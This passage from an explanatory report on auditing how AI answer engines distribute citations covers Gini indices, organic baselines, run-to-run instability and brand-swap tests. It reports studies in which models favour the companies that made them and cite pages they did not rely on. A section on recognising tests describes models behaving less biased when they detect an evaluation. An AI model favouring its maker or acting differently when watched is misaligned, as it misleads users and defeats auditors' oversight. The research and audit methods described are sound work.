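Aggarwal and colleagues chose this discount because clicks fall steeply with position in ranked lists, but people may not read a paragraph the same way. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recommends reporting position-weighted measures only as a supplement, since the position of a citation means different things in different products. A simpler adjustment is to count only the links that users see without pressing a button. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does this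 for AI Overviews by counting the top three sources separately.

### Measuring concentration

Citation share describes one source. To describe how unevenly an engine spreads its citations over all of them, researchers often use the Gini index:

G = average difference in citations between two websites ÷ (2 × average citations per website)

It is 0 if every website gets the same number and close to 1 if a single website gets nearly everything.

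Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, measured citation share in 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The questions came from real users, who compared the models' answers on a public website between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The 20 most cited outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's.

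OpenAI also had the highest Gini index, at 0.83. Perplexity scored 0.77 and Google 0.69, even though Google gave a larger share of its citations to its top 20 outlets. Yang attributes this to Perplexity citing 1,430 different news outlets and Google only 881. Many of Perplexity's extra outlets got one or two citations each, which raised its index.

The Gini index covers only websites that got at least one citation, which is a serious defect for a regulator concerned about small publishers. An engine that gives 50 citations each to two newspapers and none to anyone else scores 0, which is perfect equality. If it then moves eight of those 100 citations to local papers, giving one to each of eight papers, its score rises to 0.72. An auditor who reports the Gini index should also report the number of outlets cited and the top 20 outlets' share of citations.

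The concentration of citations should also be compared with the concentration of links in the ranked results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* did this for 55,393 trending queries sent to Google from the United States in March and April 2026. Google returned AI Overviews for 7,583 of them, with 61,212 citations in total. Citations were less concentrated than first-page links. The five most cited websites received 20.0% of the citations, while the five most frequent websites on the first page of results received 47.0% of the links there. Social media and other sites that host users' posts probably explain much of the difference, since they supplied half of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the citations. More than half of the queries were about sport, so the figures may not hold for searches on flights or medicine.

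### Choosing a baseline

Equal shares are the simplest baseline and the least defensible. If 50 pages match the query about Lisbon, each would get 2% of the citations, however bad the page. It is also unclear whether shares should be equal among pages or among kinds of site, the problem Phillips-Brown illustrated with presidential candidates. The Gini index measures distance from equal shares, so as a test of fairness it has the same weakness.

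A better baseline is a source's share of the organic results for the same queries. Anyone can see those results, and they reflect the company's own judgement of relevance, which is close to the standard in Grimmelmann's honesty test. But the sources in Google's answers differ a great deal from those in its organic results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 31.5% of the cited domains appeared in the top five results, 48.0% in the top ten and 70.2% anywhere on the first page. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries on Google's ordinary search and five generative systems in September 2025, and found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were outside the top ten organic results and 27% were outside the top 100.

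Studies also define overlap in different ways. Suppose an answer cites eight websites, the list shows five, and three appear in both. The overlap is 38% of the cited websites or 60% of the listed ones. The Jaccard index, which divides the shared websites by all the different websites in either set, gives 30%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five organic results. That figure is a share of the listed pages, so it isn't comparable to the 31.5% above, which is a share of the cited pages.

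The choice of which organic results to compare with the overviews can reverse a finding. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* scored news websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sources cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all first-page results. When the comparison used only the top three results, the overviews scored slightly lower, at 0.74 against 0.75. Google's defenders and critics could therefore each choose the comparison that supports their view.

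A low overlap between the sources an AI answer cites and the ordinary search results is not in itself a sign of unfairness. Grossman and colleagues compared sources for 11,500 queries in December 2025, using a measure that gives extra weight to the top of each list. Google's organic results and its AI Overviews scored 0.23 out of 1. On a sample of 100 queries, the ordinary results of Google and Bing scored only 0.14, so Google's answers resembled its own list more than Bing's list did. Overlap also falls because of fan-out, in which the engine runs extra searches related to the user's query. A page found by searching for "Stansted to Lisbon prices" may rank first for those words and nowhere for the traveller's own query. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that an outside observer can't see these extra searches, so every citation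 figure is an average over them.

The organic list may itself be biased. If Google unfairly favored YouTube to the same degree in the list and in its answers, YouTube's share of citations would match its share of organic results, and the auditor would find no bias. Using the list as a baseline tests only whether the answers add to its bias.

Another baseline is a source's share of the pages that the engine retrieved and passed to the model. It isolates the last step, in which the model picks four of ten pages to cite. In the Lisbon example, suppose that comparison sites are 20 of the 50 pages found, two of the ten passed to the model and one of the four cited. Their 25% share of the citations looks fair next to their 20% share of the pages passed to the model, but the engine had already cut their share from 40% to 20%. Such cuts could well be common. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tested several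 ways of ranking pages for a language model and found that the balance between groups in the generated text closely followed the balance in the retrieved pages.

Outsiders can't currently compare the pages an answer service cites with the pages it retrieved. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that sells citation measurements, examined four public answer services and found that the data fields that look like lists of retrieved pages behave like citations written together with the answer. Only an auditor with access to the provider's records could make the comparison.

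### A gap that comes from the choice of queries

The same baseline can give very different results for different samples of queries. Suppose an auditor asks 400 how-to questions, such as how to fix a tap, and 600 questions of other kinds. Each answer has four citations, and the provider's own video site gets 800 of the 4,000 citations, or 20%.

| Query type | Answers | All citations | Citations to the video site | Share |
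|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to | 400 | 1,600 | 720 | 45% |
| Other | 600 | 2,400 | 80 | 3.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

Only 10% of ordinary search traffic consists of how-to questions. With that mix, the video site's expected share is 10% of 45% plus 90% of 3.3%, or 7.5%. The auditor compares 20% with 7.5% and reports that the provider favours its own site by a factor of 2.7.

Suppose the video site's share of the organic results is also 45% for how-to queries and 3.3% for the others. Then the whole gap comes from the sample, which contains four times as many how-to questions as ordinary traffic does. The provider's answers cite the video site exactly in proportion to its share of the organic results. The auditor should have compared citation share with organic share within each type of query before combining the results.

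Combining question types can also hide favouritism. Suppose the video site's organic shares are still 45% for how-to questions and 3.3% for others, but it gets 30% of how-to citations and 13.3% of the others. It then has 480 plus 320 citations, again 800 of 4,000. This total matches the organic baseline, yet outside how-to questions the site gets four times its organic share.

Even comparing citation shares within query types does not determine how much each type should count. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, argue for measuring an offer's visibility across a whole platform rather than its position in selected searches. They applied two such tests to Amazon in three countries and found almost no evidence that it favoured its own offers. To do the same for an answer engine, an auditor would need to know how often people ask each kind of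 question, and only the provider has complete data on that.

YouTube was the most cited website in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, with 5.49% of citations, but that share means little without a baseline. Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews with organic results for the same queries, and found that AI Overviews drew on youtube.com and google.com for significantly more queries than the organic results did. The mix of queries can't explain that difference, so it is better evidence of self-preferencing, though there are innocent explanations. Google often shows videos in a separate strip, which a baseline made up only of ordinary links would miss. A citation of YouTube is also a citation of the video's creator, often a person or broadcaster with no tie to Google, so the auditor has to decide whether to count it as a benefit to Google, the creator or both.

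### How much the answers change from run to run

An answer engine often cites different sources when asked the same question twice. Language models choose words partly at random, and the retrieval step may also return different pages. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for organic results.

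Most of this variation appears within a day. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German-language questions about consumer markets to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity over about 45 days. The average Jaccard overlap between one day's sources and the next day's was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the market, and 0.32 to 0.43 when they repeated the questions within 24 hours. News and updates to the engines can't explain much of the instability, because the sources differed almost as much over a few hours as overnight.

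| Audit | What the researchers repeated | Jaccard overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | 100 queries, twice at the same time | Organic results 0.78; AI Overviews 0.66; Gemini 0.46 |
| Schulte and colleagues | 32 questions, up to ten times within 24 hours | Gemini 0.51; AI Mode 0.32; Perplexity 0.28; ChatGPT 0.23 |
| Sielinski | Up to 200 queries on each of three products, daily for nine days | Perplexity 0.50; SearchGPT 0.33 to 0.40; Gemini 0.29 to 0.31 |
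| Mehri and colleagues | 100 queries, three times on each occasion | ChatGPT 0.30 |

Schulte and colleagues found Gemini to be the most stable engine, while Sielinski found it the least stable. The researchers used different questions and time gaps, and some counted pages while others counted websites. An overlap figure from one audit is therefore a poor benchmark for another, so each audit has to measure its own noise. Mehri and colleagues prove that this requires running each query at least twice on the same occasion. With one run a day, an auditor can't tell an engine that picks sources at random each time from one that changes its sources daily.

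A publisher can conclude little from a missing citation. Mehri and colleagues calculate that if a newspaper asks an engine a question three times and is never cited, the engine might still cite it in as many as 63% of answers. After a single try, the figure is 95%. Variation between answers can even be a fair way to divide attention. Two newspapers with equally good reports of a court case might each be cited in half the answers, and either could produce a screenshot of an answer that left it out.

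Differences between sources need the same caution. In a sample of 200 queries about running gear on SearchGPT, Sielinski found that Tom's Guide had 9.5% of citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The intervals overlap, so the gap could be chance. Small publishers, the sources most likely to suffer from indirect discrimination, are probably also those for which an auditor needs the most data. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, answers about smaller communities were considerably less reproducible than answers about larger ones.

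Schulte and colleagues suggest starting with seven or eight repetitions per question. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, objects that this number comes from a small set of Swiss queries. It recommends repeating until the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand, and varying the date and the wording. When Grossman and colleagues made changes as small as replacing "what is" with "what's" or removing a question mark, the similarity of the sources in AI Overviews fell to 0.49, from 0.69 for two runs of an identical query. The similarity of organic results fell less, from 0.86 to 0.74.

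Adding more queries on the same day doesn't replace repeating the measurement on other days. If something about that day affects all the answers, such as a faulty index, 10,000 queries give a very precise estimate of an unusual day. Saved copies cause a similar problem. *Scoring With the Engine* found that its snapshots for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates. This looked like perfect stability, but the second snapshot may have added no new observation.

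The rule for combining runs matters as much as the number of runs. Mehri and colleagues checked AI Overviews over 11 to 13 rounds. The website appeared in at least one round for 72% of query-website pairs, but in an average single round for 19%. A provider accused of excluding small sites could report the 72%, and its accuser the 19%, from the same data.

### Citations that do not support the text

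Citation share gives a source the same credit whether or not its page supports the sentence next to the link. Early answer engines often cited pages that did not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

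Newer figures are better, at least for Google. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each against the text of the cited pages. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of claims. In 7.0% of cases no cited page mentioned the claim, in 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and in 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another. The true rate may be lower, partly because the researchers couldn't read posts on social media or video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited such sites, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some errors were also weather forecasts that had changed before the researchers fetched the page.

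The two studies are not directly comparable because Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences against the links attached to them, which is a harder test than checking a short claim against every page the overview cites. It is safe to say that unsupported claims have become less common in the most widely used product, but not by how much.

A wrong citation can be worse for a publisher than none. If the Lisbon answer credits the newspaper with a false claim about baggage fees, the newspaper gains a citation but loses some readers' trust. An accurate citation can also be unwelcome, for example if the answer says that the comparison site's advertised fares from £20 are out of date. The site still gets a link, 25% of the citations and credit for every word in the sentence that warns people off it. None of the formulas distinguishes a recommendation from a warning, so an auditor who wants to do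 that has to read or classify the answers.

### Influence without a citation

A source can also influence an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a test in which a model was given ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. When the researchers removed the documents one at a time, removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one of the two cited documents had little effect. This is a single example, and a change after a removal may be only in wording, but it fits Wallat and colleagues' finding that models often cite pages they did not rely on.

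*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the websites that models visited, according to their logs, with those they cited. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers and GPT-4o gave none in 25%. Perplexity's Sonar visited many more relevant sites than it credited. GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, probably because the logs listed only the pages it went on to cite. An auditor who relied on those logs would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had credited almost every site it visited.

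If an engine cites fewer sources, the shares of those that remain go up. If it drew equally on a newspaper and its provider's own travel guide in every answer, but credited the newspaper only half the time, the newspaper's citation share would be a third and the guide's two thirds. An auditor who sees only the links can't distinguish this from a case in which the guide was twice as useful.

Citations also differ in how much they contribute to an answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) estimated how strongly each cited page influenced the answer's text. Pages that supplied a definition or a comparison scored about 0.15, and pages cited only as a reference scored 0.05. A comparison site that gets many reference-only links might have a high citation share but little effect on what the traveller reads.

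### Publishers and providers that aim for the number

People who know how an auditor measures citation share can try to raise their own, and Aggarwal and colleagues' main purpose was to help websites do this. For each query, they gave a model the top five Google results, chose one page at random, had a language model rewrite it and measured its position-adjusted share again. Adding statistics, quotations and references raised visibility by up to 40%, and by up to 37% on Perplexity. The 40% figure comes from GPT-3.5, an old model, but the work started an industry. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses the same formulas to score automated rewriting.

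Some of the work publishers do to gain citations improves their pages. *What Gets Cited* (2026) tested 18 features on six models, and all six strongly penalised pages that strayed from the topic, gave no price or carried an old date. Formatting made no difference. A travel agency could gain citations by adding its prices, which helps readers, or by changing the date on an old page, which doesn't. A rise in share may therefore reflect better information, a false date or the money to hire a consultant. A chain of travel agencies can afford the consultant more easily than a single shop, and its larger share would then look like a preference for big brands. All six models also favoured pages nearer the top of the list they were given, and the provider, not the publisher, can choose that order.

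Providers could game the measure too. In the example above, the provider's video site had 800 of 4,000 citations. If the provider added four more links to other websites behind a "show all" button in every answer, the total would rise to 8,000 and the video site's share would fall from 20% to 10%, though the text would be the same and hardly anyone would see the new links. Counting only the visible links would prevent this. Measuring word share would too, provided the new links were not attached to any sentence. A single formula fixed in advance would be easier to game, so a regulator should use several and publish the results of all of them.

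### When unequal shares justify an inquiry

Unequal citation shares are normal and don't show discrimination by themselves, because a share doesn't show whether the sources were comparable or why the engine treated them differently. Reuters may get far more citations than a local paper because it covers far more stories. Even when a source's share falls below a good baseline, the cause may be a paywall, a slow website or a decision to opt out.

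A gap in citation share is worth investigating when the auditor has compared the same queries, the gap is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the favoured group is defined by a fact that the provider should not consider. Timing can strengthen the case. If a newspaper's share falls by half in the week after it sues the provider, while similar papers' shares stay level, the provider should have to explain the fall.

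Grossman and colleagues found a gap that comes close to meeting this standard. Websites can keep their pages out of the Gemini assistant's training and answers by blocking Google-Extended. Google says that this has no effect on Search or AI Overviews. Yet AI Overviews were significantly less likely than organic results to cite websites that blocked it, after the researchers controlled for the query and the website's popularity and subject. The UK requirement forbids Google to take such opt-outs into account when it ranks results. The data are from December 2025, before the CMA imposed the rule, and there may be an innocent cause. Sites that block Google-Extended may also have stricter paywalls, or Google's model may assess a page less accurately if its training left out that publisher's work. Only Google can check these explanations, so the CMA would have good grounds to ask for them.

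Yang's figures for OpenAI raise a similar question about licences. After Reuters, OpenAI's models most often cited the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time, which together took about 30% of its news citations. OpenAI had already announced content deals with all four. The deals might have led to the citations, or OpenAI might have signed with the outlets whose reporting its users needed most. A licence may also give the models fuller text. Yang did not compare the shares with organic results for the same questions, so there is no baseline. The legal position is also weaker, because the UK requirement binds only Google. If a deal does raise an outlet's chance of being cited, the Platform-to-Business Regulation would probably require OpenAI to disclose that, but would not require it to stop.

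## Tests that change one fact about a source

A counterfactual test can show why an engine preferred one page to another, which a citation share can't. It changes one fact about a source, such as its owner, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the answer changes. In the Lisbon example, an auditor could give the model the same fare page twice, once with the provider's brand and once with a rival's. If the model cites the page more often under the provider's brand, the fares and wording can't explain the difference.

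This kind of test comes close to the legal idea of equal treatment, which applies only to comparable cases. A page and its relabelled copy differ only in the label, whereas two newspapers' reports of the same trial always differ in other ways too. The auditor can therefore test directly whether the engine would have cited the page if it had belonged to someone else. The relabelled copy also serves as the baseline, which is hard to choose for citation shares.

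### From job applications to search engines

Investigators of housing discrimination in the United States have long sent out pairs of people with similar incomes and histories, one Black and one white, to ask about the same flat. Hiring researchers do the same with matched résumés that differ only in the name. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) recounts that these résumé studies found employers favoured names associated with white people. A landlord or employer can usually explain away a single rejection, but not a pattern across hundreds of pairs.

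In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig and colleagues proposed that researchers adapt this method to online platforms, for example with software that poses as different users. In an audit of Google Search published in 2018, Robertson and colleagues collected results pages from the computers of 187 volunteers after Donald Trump's inauguration and found little evidence that Google tailored political results to the person searching.

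Audits like these compared what different users saw. The researchers couldn't change who owned a page in Google's index, so they couldn't test whether ownership alone affected its ranking, which is the test that matters most to a publisher. Part of this test is easy with a language model, because the model reads its sources as text and anyone can edit that text first.

### What an auditor can change

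The easiest test changes the user's prompt. An auditor might tell the engine that the traveller usually books through the provider's own flight service, then repeat the question naming a rival's service instead. This works on the ordinary product and can show whether answers favour the company that makes the model. It can't show whether the engine treats pages differently according to their owner, since the pages stay the same. The change in the user's words can also be a proper reason for a different answer.

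An auditor can isolate the effect of ownership by giving the model a set of pages and changing the brand, web address or stated owner of one of them. But this tests only how the model chooses among pages it already has, so it can't show whether the provider's search would fetch a comparison site at all.

A test inside the live system can cover the whole process. For a random half of queries, the software could treat the provider's own flight pages as another company's, or a licensed newspaper as unlicensed. This is also the only reliable way to test facts that don't appear on a page, such as whether the publisher advertises with Google or has sued it. Outsiders can only roughly imitate this. A publisher could set up two groups of similar new websites, buy Google adverts for one group chosen at random, and compare how often each group is cited over a few months. Anything better needs the provider's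 cooperation or a regulator's order.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs 500 paired trials. In each one, the model gets the same question and the same ten pages twice, except that the brand on one fare page differs.

| | Cites the page under the rival's brand | Does not cite it under the rival's brand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the page under the provider's brand | 150 | 60 | 210 |
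| Does not cite it under the provider's brand | 30 | 260 | 290 |
| Total | 180 | 320 | 500 |

The model cites the page in 42% of trials under the provider's brand and 36% under the rival's, a gap of 6 percentage points. To find out whether chance could have produced this, the auditor can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 410 trials in which the brand made no difference and looks at the other 90. If the brand had no effect, each of those 90 would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin, and the auditor would expect about 45 on each side. The actual split was 60 to 30. The test measures how uneven that is:

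(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If the brand had no effect, the test statistic would reach 10 less than 0.2% of the time, so the brand almost certainly matters. How much it matters is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points.

The model might also have changed its citations if the auditor had run the same prompt twice. This run-to-run variation doesn't favour either brand, so it doesn't create a gap on average, but it can hide a real one. Suppose the answers vary so much that the two halves of a pair are no more alike than answers to two different questions. The citation rates could still be 42% and 36%, but the page would appear only under the provider's brand in about 134 trials and only under the rival's in about 104. McNemar's statistic would fall to 3.8 and p would rise to just over 0.05, so the evidence for the same gap would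 be weak.

The auditor therefore needs more trials when the engine is less stable. For an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap at the usual 5% significance threshold, the auditor needs about 390 pairs at the noise level in the table and about 1,040 in the noisier case. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many. Running some identical prompts twice before the main test shows how much noise to expect.

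Five hundred trials also need to be independent of one another. An auditor who asks ten questions 50 times each learns mostly about those ten questions. Monaco and colleagues accounted for this by using the question as the unit of analysis when they calculated their margins of error.

The order of the pages needs the same care. Chen and Koudas (2026) found in *What Drives AI Citations?* that the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first in a list of eight and in 43% when it came last. The model behind Gemini showed no such effect. An auditor who accidentally let the provider's page move up the list could find a gap nearly three times as large as the one in the example, even if there were no favouritism.

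### Do models favour the companies that make them?

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that some AI models favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories that were damaging to one of those companies, and used other models to score how favourable each response was. They compared each company's models with everyone else's on the same stories, to account for some scandals being less serious than others. On a scale where 0 means no loyalty and 1 means complete loyalty, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no evidence of loyalty in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

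In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt in which a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. They changed only the company's name. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models were neutral, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

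Another of their tests is closer to citation. The user has to choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asks only for relevant research papers. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to worry less about the dull one. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper was the same in both cases, and its authors had no stake in the question. A source can therefore gain or lose a mention because of how it serves the provider's interests, even if the provider doesn't own it.

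Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents to grade texts that one model had written but that were labeled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to texts labeled Claude Opus 3 than to those labeled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite in one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

The bias may depend on a single line in the model's standing instructions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to rate a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, the model rated the proposal 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave ratings of 5.60 and 5.88 respectively. Providers routinely tell a chatbot its name, and on this evidence, that alone might bias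 its judgements.

For the UK rule, which binds only Google, these results are mildly reassuring. Gemini models showed little or no loyalty to Google in the two larger studies from 2026. However, *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google's services in the code it wrote, and suggests that Google's training data may have contained many good examples of them. That model is much older, and writing code differs greatly from search, but giving opinions about a company also differs from choosing its pages. None of these experiments swapped the owner of a YouTube or Google Flights page and counted citations, so they can't settle whether Google's answers favour either service.

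### Known and unknown brands

There is more evidence on brands in general. Monaco and colleagues asked four models to rank five product pages for each of 24 shopping questions from the Italian market. They changed only the brand and product names on one page in each set. Over 38,400 rankings, that page ranked an average of 0.44 places higher with its real names than with invented ones. Rewriting the page in the styles that consultants recommend moved it by only 0.02 places.

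In this test, a page did not rank significantly higher with a more famous real brand than with a less famous one, but with the less famous brand it still ranked 0.19 places higher than with an invented one. That is bad for new companies but less so for small established ones, such as a travel agency that has been on the web for twenty years.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) produced a much more extreme result. It offered models ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented, and the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The two findings can be reconciled because when products are otherwise identical, the name is the only thing to choose by, so even a weak preference can decide every trial. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the brand is breaking a tie. The experiment doesn't show that the brand name would override a real difference in quality.

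Chen and Koudas compared the effect of names with noise, the variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt. They built 60 sets of five products from real questions, with profiles of equal length, and showed them to the models with the names hidden or visible. Revealing the brands changed which products reached the top three 2.1 times as much as noise did in ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much in Gemini's. The cable company Spectrum lost 33 points in ChatGPT's model once its name appeared. Revealing the names of the publishers that had written about the products had a much smaller effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times the noise.

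### Source labels

That last result offers publishers limited reassurance, because Chen and Koudas measured which products the models recommended, not which publishers they credited. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of publisher. It used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each, and had the models pick one of the three. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names among the articles, the choices shifted noticeably towards whichever article now carried a favoured name. Several models picked right-leaning stories much more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse.

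Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough label test, in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let the models run their own web searches. Another model, which couldn't see where an item came from, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. Among items that met the same requirements, every model favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

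The researchers then took pairs of equally suitable items, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and swapped their source labels, leaving the titles and content unchanged. They showed each pair in both orders. All 12 models chose the same content more often under the favoured label in all three fields, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. The effect was largest for shopping and smallest for hotels, where one or two of the gaps could be chance.

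Song and colleagues also hid web addresses and source names in the original lists of results. Restoring them raised the favoured sites' scores by 5.8 points on average and lowered the avoided sites' by 5.9. For the most common sites, the typical preference was +15 points if favoured and −18 if avoided, so the addresses and names seem to explain only part of the preference, with the rest due to real differences between the results. A comparison site that loses citations may be losing them for both reasons.

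### Machine-written text

A model might also prefer text that resembles its own. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) traces this idea to Dai and colleagues, who found that retrievers, the programs that fetch pages for a model, favoured machine-written passages over human ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that training on examples of relevant passages can cause this preference. Retrievers trained this way favoured machine-written text in nearly every combination of model and dataset, even after the researchers lengthened that text to make the comparison fairer. General-purpose retrievers without this training gave mixed results.

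The preference may not extend to the model that writes the answer. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) had models transform documents before other models read them. The reading models seemed to prefer text from a model of their own family, but the apparent preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether the rewritten document still contained the answer. Audits could have the same problem, because a model that rewrites a page may drop a price or a date, and the test then changes two facts instead of one.

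If the bias in retrieval is real, a newspaper that writes its own travel advice could lose its place to a site that used a model to paraphrase the same advice. The UK's list of forbidden considerations doesn't cover this, because the engine would be favouring the page for its style, not its owner.

### When a name is real evidence

Providers may object that a model can infer something true from a brand, such as that a famous airline is less likely to be fraudulent. Some preferences in these experiments look sensible for this reason. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a paper with the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s name on it 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision.

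The objection justifies some reliance on names, but not as much as the models showed. Chen and Koudas told the models that the names were random and carried no information. The same product profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers from ChatGPT's model under one name and 39% under another. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items in which one met the user's requirements slightly less well, and looked at cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the model selected the worse item 68% of the time at the median. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Better reviews or clearer descriptions may explain some of that difference, because the sites were classed as favoured based on the models' own earlier choices.

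Site names also seem to influence models more when other information is missing. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products in a pair, the favoured site's lead shrank in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

For a self-preferencing case, the auditor has to separate the effect of a brand's reputation from the effect of the provider owning it. The auditor can swap the provider's brand for an equally well-known rival's, or run the same swap on models from several companies. If every model prefers YouTube's label to a smaller video site's, reputation is the likely cause. If only Google's model does, that suggests self-preferencing. This is better evidence than a comparison of ordinary rankings, because every model sees identical pages.

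### Artificial pages and real products

Relabelled pages can look odd. No other website mentions an invented brand, and a page about one firm's product may read strangely under another firm's name. Monaco and colleagues tried to measure this and found that giving the page to a different real brand lowered its ranking by only 0.08 places more than keeping the true brand with an invented product, a difference that could be chance. But when they replaced all the names with placeholders and asked the models whose page it was, the models guessed correctly 38% of the time, so the remaining text can reveal the owner even after a swap.

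Auditors can make the setting more natural. *CITECHOICE* (2026) replays saved pages to a model with instructions like those a search product would use, without telling it that documents are being compared. Khan and colleagues found that a model's stated source preferences often differed from its choices in a realistic task, which is another reason not to ask models directly which sources they prefer.

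A more serious problem is that the product people use may behave differently from the model researchers test. Most researchers reach models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that companies offer to software developers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini and to the matching APIs, usually within a fifth of a second of each other. On average, the website and the API shared only 12.0% of the domains they displayed for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Ordinary variation between runs must explain some of this, but other audits found more overlap between repeated runs. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o overwhelmingly linked its own name to positive words on ChatGPT's website, but was neutral through the API until they told it which model it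 was.

Laboratory tests can also miss bias that arises earlier, when the model writes its searches. Chen and Koudas report that, in their main dataset, ChatGPT added a brand the user never mentioned to 28% of its searches. It wrote a brand into its searches in 67% of cases when it already associated that brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise. Monaco and colleagues found a similar pattern for travel. Of the least popular brands that GPT mentioned, 7% were already in its first search, compared with 45% of the most popular. A well-known airline may therefore have an advantage before the model receives any pages, and swapping labels on ten fixed pages would not reveal it.

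A label test is therefore good evidence that a model can treat owners differently, but weaker evidence of how often users see the effect. An auditor who finds a large gap in the laboratory has a strong reason to ask for a test in the live system, but not finding one does not show that the product is fair.

### Recognising a test

A provider that knows what a test looks like could behave well only during tests. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution until they were over. A language model may respond differently to something that looks like a test even if nobody at the company is trying to cheat. In Finke and Casper's experiment, two Claude models remarked in at least 23 responses that the user might be testing them, for example with fabricated stories about Anthropic. At all four companies where the researchers found loyalty, the newest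 models showed the least. This could mean that loyalty is fading or that newer models are better at spotting tests.

Betley and colleagues tested this directly in a different task, where a charity donation depended on the model's estimate. Adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average. Tests that models can easily recognise as tests probably understate favouritism, so a finding of no favouritism is less reliable than a finding of some.

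Auditors can make tests harder to detect by using questions that real people have asked, spreading them over several days and internet connections, and submitting the two halves of each pair separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took questions from logs of real conversations and sent them through household internet connections in the Netherlands. Random changes to ordinary traffic inside the live system would be even harder for the model to detect. The company would know about them, though, so someone else should choose which queries and pages to change.

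### An effect without intent

Suppose the 6-point gap remains after all these checks and the fare page does get more citations under the provider's brand, though no engineer asked for this and no policy mentions it. Whether it breaks the law depends on the wording of the rule.

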